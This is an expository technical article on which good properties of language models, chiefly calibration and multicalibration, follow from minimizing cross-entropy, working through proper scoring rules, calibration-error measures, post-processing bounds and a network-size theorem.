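# Which good properties of AI models come free from minimizing the training loss

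## Pretraining, proper losses, and what it means for a property to come free

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. This loss has no term for well-judged confidence, fairness across groups of people, truth, or an internal model of the world that the text describes, but some of these properties appear anyway. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4, before any further training, answered multiple-choice questions with probabilities that closely tracked how often its answers were right.

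If such a property follows from the objective rather than from luck, developers can count on it as long as they minimize the same loss on similar data. They have reason to check it again once they switch to another objective, as nearly all of them do in the later stages of training.

### Next-token prediction and the stages of training

Let x be the text so far and y the token that follows. The model produces a probability distribution over possible next tokens, q(· | x), and its loss on y is −log q(y | x). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 nats if the model gave y a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats if it gave y a probability of 0.01. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The cross-entropy loss is the average of this loss over the data.

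The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. So the model with the lowest next-token loss is also the model under which the corpus is most probable. Statisticians call choosing this model maximum likelihood estimation, and *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes pretraining this way. Pretraining therefore fits a distribution over entire texts, even though the network emits one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues remark that, statistically, describing a model as "autocomplete" is no more meaningful than noting that people speak one word at a time.

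A base model is a language model with this training and no other. Everything afterwards goes under the name of post-training. The Allen Institute for AI has published one complete pipeline in unusual detail. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens that accustom the model to long documents. For the version that reasons step by step, three kinds of post-training follow:

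- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on pairs of prompts and good responses. The loss is still cross-entropy; only the text has changed.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected.
- Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model whenever a fixed rule, such as a check on the answer to a mathematical problem, accepts its output.

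DPO is a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, annotators rank pairs of outputs and a second network learns to predict the rankings (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026). The language model then learns to score well with that network, while a penalty keeps it close to where it started. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines RLVR as replacing the learned reward with a deterministic checker. Ettinger and colleagues also ran RLVR on their base model without fine-tuning it first, to see how the pretraining data affects the result.

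Midtraining makes base models harder to distinguish from post-trained ones. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models now generally include this stage. In its recipe for NVIDIA's Nemotron models, about a tenth of the midtraining tokens are records of AI agents at work, laid out in a chat format. The recipe leaves parts of the text out of the loss, including the responses from the agents' tools. The loss is cross-entropy throughout, but training does not push the model to predict the omitted tokens well. A recent "base model" may therefore fit the strict definition only loosely, and any argument from the pretraining loss applies only to the tokens included in that loss.

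### Proper losses

Cross-entropy belongs to a family of scores that meteorologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the family to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a way to grade forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not game. A loss is proper if a forecaster who believes an event has probability p minimizes their expected loss by stating p. It is strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a higher expected loss.

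Brier's own score is the squared loss. Let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, let p be the true probability of rain, and let v be the stated one. The expected loss is

E[(y − v)²] = p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = (v − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on v, and (v − p)² is zero when v = p and positive otherwise, so the true probability p is the unique minimizer.

Some reasonable-looking losses don't behave this way. For example, the absolute error |y − v| has expected value p + (1 − 2p)v. With a 70 percent chance of rain, this is 0.7 − 0.4v, which is lowest at v = 1, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by saying that rain is certain.

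For cross-entropy the same result comes from splitting the loss in two. If the data follow the distribution p and the model states q, then

Σ p(y) log 1/q(y) = Σ p(y) log 1/p(y) + Σ p(y) log p(y)/q(y).

The sum on the left is the expected cross-entropy. The first sum on the right is the entropy of the data, H(p), which measures how unpredictable the data are to someone who knows their distribution exactly. The remaining term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model, KL(p‖q), which is the extra expected loss from using q when the true distribution is p. Since log t is never more than t − 1, the negative of the divergence, Σ p log(q/p), is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), which is at most 0. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p.

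If rain has probability 0.7 and the model states 0.9, the expected loss is 0.765 nats, of which 0.611 is entropy and 0.154 is divergence, the part due to the model's error. For text, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that the expected loss, averaged over contexts, equals the entropy of the next token given its context plus the average divergence. Training cannot reduce the loss below that entropy.

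### What "comes free" means

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, call a model ε-loss-optimal for a class of models, such as all networks of a certain size, if no model in the class has an expected loss lower by more than ε. A property comes free when every near-minimizer in this sense has it, at least approximately, although the loss contains no term for it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, similarly use "for free" for a regularity that arises without anyone imposing it.

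Showing that some model in a class has a property is much weaker than showing that minimizing the loss produces a model with that property. A class may contain a perfectly calibrated model, one whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies, even though minimizing the loss produces a poorly calibrated one. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Half the cases in the data are positive, so a model that always answers 0.5 is calibrated, and logistic regression can represent that model. But the fitted classifier is badly calibrated, because a badly calibrated model achieves a lower loss.

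Other properties come from the optimizer, the architecture or the length of training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, isolated these effects using artificial text whose true probabilities they could compute, which let them train networks to nearly the lowest possible loss. (The networks filled in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, but the loss was also cross-entropy.) Networks kept improving at other tasks when training continued after the loss had settled. Larger networks did better on these tasks than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Networks trained with an additional objective, meant to worsen performance on the other tasks, did worse at equal loss. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to the usual training algorithm's tendency to settle in flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly alter the loss.

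Their experiments also show a limit on which internal features of a network can come free. The loss depends only on the output probabilities, so two networks with identical outputs have the same loss even if they work differently inside. An internal feature can therefore come free in the strict sense only if a network can't produce good outputs without it.

Models also copy some properties from their data. A model trained on courteous letters writes courteously, and the same training on abusive forum posts would produce abuse. Similarly, Chen and colleagues argue that next-token prediction cannot be expected to give a model good coverage of a task unless the corpus already covers that task. Retraining on different text is a reasonable way to distinguish copied properties from those that come free. Unlike courtesy, calibration should reappear on any corpus if it comes free, measured against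 that corpus's own frequencies.

### Why the simplest argument is too weak

The shortest case for good properties runs as follows.

1. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so the best of all possible predictors is the ground-truth predictor, which gives each next token its true probability in the data.
2. Training finds this best predictor.
3. The data distribution has the property in question.
4. Therefore the trained model has it too.

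A theorem shows that the ground truth is the unique optimum. When predictions depend on a context, though, the version Waghmare and Ziegel state guarantees this only for contexts that occur. If a prompt has no chance of appearing in the training data, the model's answer to it does not affect the loss.

Training does not reach the optimum. Kalai and colleagues note that matching the training distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data, and real networks also have limited capacity. Nobody can measure directly how far a model is from the optimum, because the true distribution of text is unknown. The loss of the best available model gives an upper limit on the entropy, and *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) puts that limit at about 0.71 bits per byte for its sample of text. On other text, with contexts of 512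 bytes, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from published models to a floor of about 0.593. On that text, Kimi-K2-Base, a strong open model, has a loss of 0.638 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a loss of 0.682, which are 7 and 15 percent above the floor.

A gap of seven percent guarantees little about the accuracy of a model's probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits the average error in the probability of any event to at most the square root of half the divergence in nats. Here the gap is 0.044 bits, or 0.031 nats, which gives a bound of 0.12. This bound is far too loose to establish calibration, because it allows the better of the two models to misjudge some event by 12 percentage points at a typical step.

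The choice among proper losses also matters when models are imperfect, because different proper losses rank imperfect forecasters differently, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 percent, and one forecaster says 0.01 percent while another says 3 percent. Squared loss favors the first forecaster because 0.01 percent is closer to the true probability. Cross-entropy favors the second because it heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to an event that happens. Both losses have the same perfect minimizer, so we can't see this difference by considering only perfect minimizers.

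The premise about the data holds for some properties and fails for others. The true distribution is calibrated by definition, but it is not truthful, because people write falsehoods. A perfect predictor of their writing would reproduce those falsehoods as often as they occur.

The argument would hold if the class of models contained the ground truth. In their paper on multicalibration, Błasiok and colleagues say that the good properties follow easily under this assumption, but they call the result not particularly insightful because nobody expects the assumption to hold in practice.

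### The cheap-change test

A better argument doesn't require the model to minimize the loss perfectly. If a simple change would lower the loss of any model that lacked the property, then a well-trained model probably has the property already, because training would have made the change.

Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that is 70 percent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 percent of them. Lowering its confidence to 60 percent on all of them reduces cross-entropy by 0.023 nats per question, or squared loss by 0.01. The model needs no new facts about the questions to do this, only the ability to detect when its confidence is 70 percent and lower it. They call a model locally loss-optimal when no adjustment from some stated set would lower its expected loss. Such a model may still be far from the ground truth.

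A property comes free if, for every model in the class that lacks it, some change that stays within the class lowers the loss by more than ε. No model without the property is then ε-loss-optimal, so every ε-loss-optimal model has it. Logistic regression fails this condition because correcting its confidence would lower its loss, but the corrected model would no longer be a logistic regression.

Each use of the test combines a mathematical claim with a judgment about training. The mathematical claim is that the change lowers the loss, which can usually be proved. Kalai and colleagues, for instance, consider scaling the probability of every text that a model rates above a certain threshold, and show that a particular calibration error equals the rate at which the loss changes with the scaling. It is harder to establish that the change is easy to implement and that training would have found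 it. In their paper on calibration, Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that a few additional layers could implement a simple correction, and that engineers would have added those layers if the gain were noticeable. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise prove that calibration is equivalent to local loss optimality, but then assume that pretraining exhausts the easy improvements, which they support only partially with theory. In their multicalibration paper, Błasiok and colleagues explicitly warn that their theorem describes near-minimizers of the loss, and ask readers not to take it as "fairness comes for free from optimizing neural networks".

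Sometimes the test gives no reason to expect a property because the change that would lower the loss requires a lot of computation. For example, a model that has to predict the plain text after an encrypted message could lower its loss by decrypting the message, but it would have to break the cipher. Low loss on ordinary text isn't evidence that the model can do this.

### Errors that hardly move the loss

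The test can also fail because the gain is too small. Suppose that on one token in ten million, a model gives the right token 1/148 of the probability it should, which adds 5 nats to the loss on that token. Fixing this error would lower the average loss by only 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats per token.

For comparison, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a 300-million-parameter model five times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.008, roughly 16,000 times the effect of the rare error. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) likewise finds variation between runs well above 0.002 for a 124-million-parameter model. Nobody could therefore detect the error from the loss, and a model within a thousandth of a nat of the optimum could make two thousand separate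 errors of this size.

Training may still correct such an error. In a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens it would come up 590,000 times, and each occurrence pushes the weights toward the right answer. But a low average loss does not show that the error is absent. Good behavior in one rare situation, however important, has almost no effect on the average loss, unlike a property that shows in nearly every sentence.

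*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that some errors of this kind are unavoidable for transformers, the standard architecture of language models. The task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. Changing the last digit of a long row of zeros to a one affects the network's outputs less and less as the row grows, so a network that copies the zeros with full confidence will, on a long enough row, write a zero where the one belongs. The penalty for that digit is bounded, so the average loss over the string approaches zero as the string grows, and so does the training signal from it. The proof assumes that the network always outputs its most probable digit and that its way of encoding position meets a condition that most current designs satisfy. The researchers saw the same pattern in a small transformer they had trained to copy and,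 with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

An average can also make a model look worse than it is. If an outcome has a probability of one in a thousand, a sample of a thousand cases has a 37 percent chance of not including it. The maximum likelihood model then gives it probability zero, so the model's divergence from the truth is infinite, even though it is almost always right. Chen and colleagues use a case like this to argue for looking instead at the share of texts to which a model gives less than 1/N of their true probability. In an experiment on reasoning about graphs, the average divergence kept falling during training while this share sometimes rose. Singhal and colleagues found that midtraining improved their models' loss on held-out code, but the improvement did not reliably predict how well the models would do after post-training. They therefore compared recipes by giving each model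 the same short round of fine-tuning.

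## Calibration, and why a well-trained classifier has it

Calibration is the property for which the cheap-change test has the most complete theory. Take a classifier with two possible outcomes, y = 1 and y = 0, and let f(x) be the probability it gives to y = 1 on input x. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value v that it outputs,

E[y | f(x) = v] = v.

A classifier is calibrated if an outcome occurs in a fraction v of the cases where the classifier gives it probability v. With more than two classes, researchers usually check only the class that the model rates most likely. For example, that class should be correct on 80 percent of the inputs where the model gives it a probability of 80 percent.

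A model can be calibrated without being accurate. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because the forecast is the same on wet and dry days. A second forecaster who says 90 percent before every wet day and 10 percent before every dry one is miscalibrated, because it rains on all of the days with a 90 percent forecast, but these forecasts are more useful. The expected squared loss is 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.01 for the second.

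Proper losses penalize both kinds of failure. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) builds on a standard decomposition of the expected loss into calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is the loss that would remain if you replaced each predicted probability with how often the event occurs when the model outputs that probability. The constant forecaster's 0.21 is all refinement error, and the rival's 0.01 is all calibration error.

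### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency:

ECE = E | E[y | f(x)] − f(x) |.

It is 0 for the constant forecaster and 0.1 for the rival. Networks rarely output the same probability twice, so researchers group similar predictions. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) divided the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. They then averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

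ECE is hard to estimate and can jump when the predictions barely change, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out. Suppose half of a set of pictures show cats and half show dogs, and a model predicts the probability that each picture shows a dog. If it predicts 0.5 for every picture, its ECE is 0. If it predicts 0.49 for cats and 0.51 for dogs instead, its ECE is 0.49, because none of the pictures given 0.49 are dogs and all of those given 0.51 are. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) describes the same kind of jump, from zero to nearly one half. Binning can hide the jump but doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the choice of bins. Ten equal bins have a boundary at 0.5 and give the second model an error of 0.49, while fifteen put both predictions in the middle bin and give it an error of 0. *Efficient Calibration for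 Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) explains that without bins, no finite sample is large enough to estimate ECE reliably in general.

The smooth calibration error (smCE) avoids both problems. It is the largest value of

E[(y − f(x)) · η(f(x))]

over all weighting functions η that take values between −1 and 1 and are 1-Lipschitz, which means that η never changes by more than its input does. The function η looks for a pattern in the model's errors that depends only on the model's output. ECE is the same quantity with the Lipschitz condition removed. In the example of cats and dogs, ECE puts a weight of −1 on the answer 0.49 and +1 on 0.51. A 1-Lipschitz function can give these answers weights that differ by at most 0.02, so the smooth calibration error is ½ × 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0049. That is a sensible value for a model so close to a calibrated one. In general, smooth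 calibration error is proportional, up to constant factors, to the distance from the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor, and researchers can estimate it from samples.

Most published measurements still use binned ECE. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a continuous alternative on pretrained image classifiers and found that the two agreed closely, so the published numbers for such models are probably sound.

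### Calibration means that no relabeling lowers the loss

The model in the earlier example assigns a probability of 0.7 to cases of which 60 percent are positive. Changing every 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the expected squared loss on those cases from 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.25 to 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

A function κ that changes a model's outputs in this way is called a post-processing. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing lowers its expected loss.

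Suppose first that f is calibrated. Among the cases where f outputs v, the outcome has probability v. Because the loss is proper, v is the best single prediction for those cases, so replacing it with κ(v) can't lower their average loss. Averaging over all values of v shows that applying κ can't lower the expected loss overall.

Suppose that f is not calibrated. Let κ(v) be the actual frequency of the outcome among the cases where f outputs v. Replacing each output v with κ(v) lowers the expected strictly proper loss where the two differ and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. Since they differ in a positive share of cases, the total expected loss goes down.

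Gopalan and colleagues credit this characterization to 1998 work by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, and describe calibration as a guarantee of "no regrets". Someone who bases decisions on calibrated probabilities can't do better by adjusting those probabilities first.

The proof doesn't require f to be close to the ground-truth predictor, and the constant forecaster satisfies the condition too. The class of models doesn't need to be powerful either. A decision tree, for example, sorts inputs into groups and gives each group a probability. Changing those probabilities produces another decision tree, so a tree that minimizes a proper loss is calibrated on the data used to measure that loss.

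Neural networks can't be expected to compute every post-processing. The best one for the cats and dogs would turn 0.49 into 0 and 0.51 into 1, and a network would need to be extremely sensitive to do that. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only changes of the form κ(v) = v + η(v), where η is 1-Lipschitz. They define the post-processing gap, pGap, as the largest reduction in expected squared loss that such a change can achieve, and prove that

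smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 · smCE.

Both sides follow from expanding a square. Writing f for f(x) and η for η(f(x)), the loss after the change is

E[(y − f − η)²] = E[(y − f)²] − 2E[(y − f)η] + E[η²].

The saving is therefore 2E[(y − f)η] − E[η²]. The first expectation is at most smCE and the second is never negative, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, take a function η for which β = E[(y − f)η] is as large as possible, so that β equals smCE, and change the predictions by βη instead of η. The saving becomes 2β² − β²E[η²]. Since η² is at most 1, this is at least β². (If a changed prediction falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest end only lowers the loss further.)

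The two examples show that both bounds are tight. The model that predicts 0.7 has a smooth calibration error of 0.1 and a gap of 0.01, which is exactly the square of the error. The model that predicts 0.49 and 0.51 has a smooth calibration error of 0.0049. The best allowed change moves its predictions to 0.48 and 0.52, which reduces the loss by 0.0097, just under the upper bound of 0.0098.

The lower bound shows that local loss optimality implies calibration. If no Lipschitz change to a model's outputs would reduce its squared loss by more than 0.0001, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01, however far the model is from the ground truth.

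For cross-entropy, the changes apply to the logit, ln(v/(1 − v)), which a network computes just before converting it to a probability. The upper bound would fail if they applied to the probability directly. For example, suppose a model outputs almost 0 where the true probability is 10 percent and almost 1 where it is 90 percent. Its smooth calibration error is only about 0.05, but its cross-entropy grows without limit as its outputs approach 0 and 1. With changes to the logit, the gap in nats is at least 2 · smCE². The model that outputs 0.7 could lower its cross-entropy by 0.023 nats, slightly more than the 0.02 that this bound guarantees.

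### Why networks might satisfy the condition

The theorem does not explain why training should produce a network that no simple post-processing can improve. Błasiok and colleagues suggest three reasons. They prove that idealized versions of the first two produce calibrated models, and leave the third as a conjecture.

- Engineers would already have made the improvement by adding a few layers. For real networks this argument is informal, because it assumes that engineers pursue lower test loss and that training makes good use of the extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues also formalize it as a procedure called iterative risk minimization, which provably achieves calibration but is meant for settings where the optimization is tractable.
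- Training may penalize complexity. Suppose it minimizes the squared loss plus λ times some measure of the model's complexity. Suppose also that post-processing a model in the class always gives another model in the class and adds at most 1 to its complexity. A post-processing that saved more than λ would then lower the total, which contradicts the assumption that the total was already minimal. So the gap is at most λ and the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. This is a proof, but it applies to real networks only if ordinary training implicitly minimizes an objective of this kind, which is an unproved hypothesis.
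- The optimizer may find the improvement by itself. Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, a long series of small changes to the weights that each reduce the loss on a few examples. In a deep enough network, a simple post-processing may need only a simple change to the weights, which training would have found before it ended. Błasiok and colleagues call this conjecture speculative.

Their regularization result assumes access to the true expected loss. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) extends it to finite training sets and to a standard penalty on the squared size of the model. On the training data, the smooth calibration error is at most √(λ + e), where e is the amount by which training missed the minimum. On new data, the bound has two extra terms that depend on the flexibility of the class and the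 number of examples. The result again requires that post-processing a model in the class always gives another model in the class, which easily fails. For kernel methods, a family of classifiers much simpler than neural networks, the paper proves that one common kernel meets this requirement when the input is a single number, but not when it is several. A guarantee still holds in the cases that fail, but the bound shrinks more slowly with more data.

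Logistic regression, the earlier example of miscalibration, fails in the same way. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and uses the total as the logit. Błasiok and colleagues consider a single input x. Half the cases are negative, with x uniformly distributed between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x uniformly distributed between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive case is 0 percent when x is below −1, 50 percent between −1 and 1, where the ranges overlap, and 100 percent above 1.

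The logit must be linear in x, and the line with the lowest cross-entropy has a slope of about 1.45. In the overlap, the fitted probability climbs from 19 to 81 percent, while the true probability stays at 50 percent. Just above x = 1, the model predicts about 81 percent, although every case there is positive. The expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.12.

This model has a loss of 0.424 nats, well below the 0.693 of the perfectly calibrated model that always outputs 0.5. Replacing its outputs with the observed frequencies would reduce the loss to 0.347, but no logistic regression can produce those outputs. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, nevertheless stated that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it optimizes this loss.

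### Image classifiers, and training loss versus test loss

The theorem also has to be consistent with the fact that some image classifiers are well calibrated and others are not. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Calibration got worse as they made networks deeper or wider, and better as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

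*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) measured the calibration of 180 image models from 16 families. Several of the newest families, including vision transformers, were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

Błasiok and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing training loss from test loss. Training makes a network locally optimal on its training examples, but it must be locally optimal on new inputs to be calibrated on them. A large network can learn to classify every image in a small training set correctly, then keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident, including on the kinds of images it will get wrong later. Guo and colleagues saw this late in one ResNet's training, when its test error fell from 29 to 27 percent while its test cross-entropy got worse. In the extreme case, a network that is fully confident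 in everything has a test ECE equal to its test error. With a huge training set, by contrast, training loss and test loss are nearly the same. Błasiok and colleagues point out that this also holds for the many language models that go through their training text only once.

The best direct evidence comes from *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022), which measured ECE separately on training and test images. Training ECE was close to zero for a wide range of architectures, even when the networks still made many mistakes on the training images. The difference between test and training ECE was no larger than the difference between test and training error. A vision transformer trained repeatedly on a limited set of images was well calibrated on test images early on, when its test error was above 20 percent, but became overconfident as it learned the training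 set. Networks trained on fresh images throughout kept a test ECE of about 0.05 or less. Carrell and colleagues present these results as empirical regularities with exceptions.

A more recent experiment supports the distinction but weakens the claim about training data. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten categories. Training ECE started low, rose and then fell, so networks aren't always calibrated on their training data during training. With Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of the updates in different directions, training ECE dropped almost to zero while test ECE stayed high.

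*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that stopping training early can improve the calibration of logistic regression. It studies noisy data with at least as many input features as training examples. The model class includes the ground truth, so the failure in the example with overlapping ranges can't occur. But with so many features, the model can separate the training examples perfectly, and gradient descent then increases the weights forever, pushing the probabilities toward 0 and 1. If training continues indefinitely, the average squared distance between the stated and true probabilities never falls below a positive constant. Stopping at the right time makes this distance approach zero as the number of examples grows. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true parameters, which are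 unknown in practice.

A practical substitute is to stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest, but Berta and colleagues show that this can leave a network miscalibrated. When they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the two parts of the loss, calibration error and refinement error, reached their minimums at different times, so the network with the lowest held-out loss was still miscalibrated. Across several image datasets, they could usually lower the test loss further with temperature scaling, which multiplies all of a network's logits by a single number chosen on held-out data. This counts against the argument that engineers would already have made any easy improvement, because adjusting one number is very easy and standard training hadn't done it.

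Other results are harder to explain by the amount of data. Minderer and colleagues compared models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images and found no consistent effect on calibration. For one model, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. They suspect that architecture matters more. But the comparison is a weak test of the data explanation, because all the models were then fine-tuned on the same 1.3 million images, and temperature scaling removes most of the general overconfidence that the explanation is supposed to account for.

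Underconfidence is harder to explain, because learning a training set too well should make a network too confident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer image models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were less confident than their accuracy justified on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2 percent of images with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right on 81.8 percent with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, so most of its miscalibration was again an error in overall confidence. On a newer set of test images collected in the same way, the three models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 without any correction. This happened because unfamiliar images tend to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which offset the models' underconfidence.

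The training recipe may be responsible. Hekler and colleagues list regularization and data augmentation among the possible causes, along with architecture and pretraining data. Some regularization methods change which predictions minimize the loss. Label smoothing, for example, trains the network to give the correct class a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1, so even a network that is always right minimizes its loss at only about 90 percent confidence. Separating the causes would require retraining large models with one factor changed at a time, which Hekler and colleagues leave to future work.

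## Calibration within every group

A model can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about every group in its data. Suppose half of a bank's loan applicants belong to group A, where 80 percent repay, and half to group B, where 60 percent do. A model that gives everyone a 70 percent chance of repaying is perfectly calibrated, because 70 percent of all applicants repay. But it underestimates group A's repayment rate by 10 points and overestimates group B's by 10. The post-processings from the previous section can't fix this, because they change every 70 percent prediction in the same way.

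In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration to rule out such errors. They worried about a learning algorithm that concentrates on applicants outside a disadvantaged community and gives everyone inside it the same low score. If that score equals the community's average repayment rate, the model is calibrated even within the community, yet the bank turns away members who would have repaid. So calibration within a few broad groups, such as those defined by race or sex, is not enough. Accuracy on every possible subset would require perfect prediction, so they settled for calibration within every large enough group that a computation of limited complexity can identify from the data.

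### Auditors

An auditor is a function c that takes the input x and the prediction f(x) and returns a number between −1 and 1. A predictor is multicalibrated with error γ for a class of auditors if every auditor in the class satisfies

| E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))] | ≤ γ.

For the bank, let c be 1 for group A and −1 for group B. The error y − f(x) averages +0.1 in group A and −0.1 in group B, so its product with c has expectation 0.1 in each group and overall. Adding 0.1 · c to the predictions changes them to the correct values, 0.8 for group A and 0.6 for group B. The expected squared loss falls from 0.21 to 0.20, and cross-entropy falls by 0.024 nats.

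If an auditor is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the expectation equals the average error in the group multiplied by the group's share of the data. An auditor for group A alone therefore gives 0.05, and the same γ allows larger errors in smaller groups. Auditors that use only f(x) give ordinary calibration error. Groups can also consist of prompts rather than people. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by topic, so that a predicted chance of hallucination is reliable for medical questions in particular.

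Multiaccuracy is a weaker property in which the auditors see x but not the prediction. Suppose the bank's next model predicts 80 percent for half of each group and 60 percent for the other half, and the true repayment rates are as follows.

| | Prediction: 80% | Prediction: 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% repay | 70% repay |
| Group B | 90% repay | 50% repay |

This model is calibrated overall. It's also right on average within each group, so an auditor that uses only group membership has zero correlation with the model's error. But the model's predictions are too spread out for group A and not spread out enough for group B. An auditor that uses both the group and the prediction can match the sign of the error in all four combinations of group and prediction, which gives a correlation of 0.1.

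Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that makes any predictor multicalibrated. It repeatedly finds a group where the predictions are off and corrects them. Each correction lowers the squared loss, so the process must stop, and the final predictor is at least as accurate as the original. It is also only moderately more complex than the computations that define the groups, however complicated the true probabilities are. But *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reaching a multicalibration error of ε takes about ε⁻³ examples when the number of groups grows as a power of 1/ε, compared with about ε⁻² for ordinary calibration. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.01 takes a million examples for multicalibration and ten thousand for ordinary calibration.

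### The network-size theorem

This algorithm is an extra step after training. In their multicalibration paper, Błasiok and colleagues ask whether minimizing the loss would produce the same property without that step. They conclude that it would for neural networks of most sizes, even when the networks are far from the ground-truth predictor.

A network's size is its number of nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. The predictors are networks with n nodes, and the auditors are networks with k. The proof combines three facts.

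First, any violation of multicalibration allows a lower loss. Let β = E[c · (y − f)] for some auditor c. Changing the prediction from f to f + βc lowers the expected squared loss by at least β². This follows from the calculation that gave the lower bound on the post-processing gap, with c in place of η, because that calculation used only the fact that η lies between −1 and 1, which is also true of c.

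A slightly larger network can make this correction with n + k + 2 nodes, of which n compute f, k compute c, and two keep the result between 0 and 1.

Finally, the best achievable loss can't keep dropping sharply as networks grow. OPT(n) is the lowest squared loss that networks with n nodes can achieve, and a size n is unlucky if k + 2 more nodes would lower this loss by more than α. In a sequence of sizes spaced k + 2 nodes apart, at most 1/α can be unlucky, because the loss lies between 0 and 1 and so the drops can't add up to more than 1. The sizes split into k + 2 such sequences, so at most (k + 2)/α sizes are unlucky in total.

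Suppose a network f has any other size n and a loss within ε of OPT(n). Correcting it produces a network with k + 2 more nodes and a loss at least β² lower. But no network of that larger size can have a loss more than α below OPT(n), so the correction can lower the loss by at most α + ε. Therefore β² ≤ α + ε, and f is multicalibrated with error √(α + ε). Błasiok and colleagues extend the result to other proper losses, including cross-entropy.

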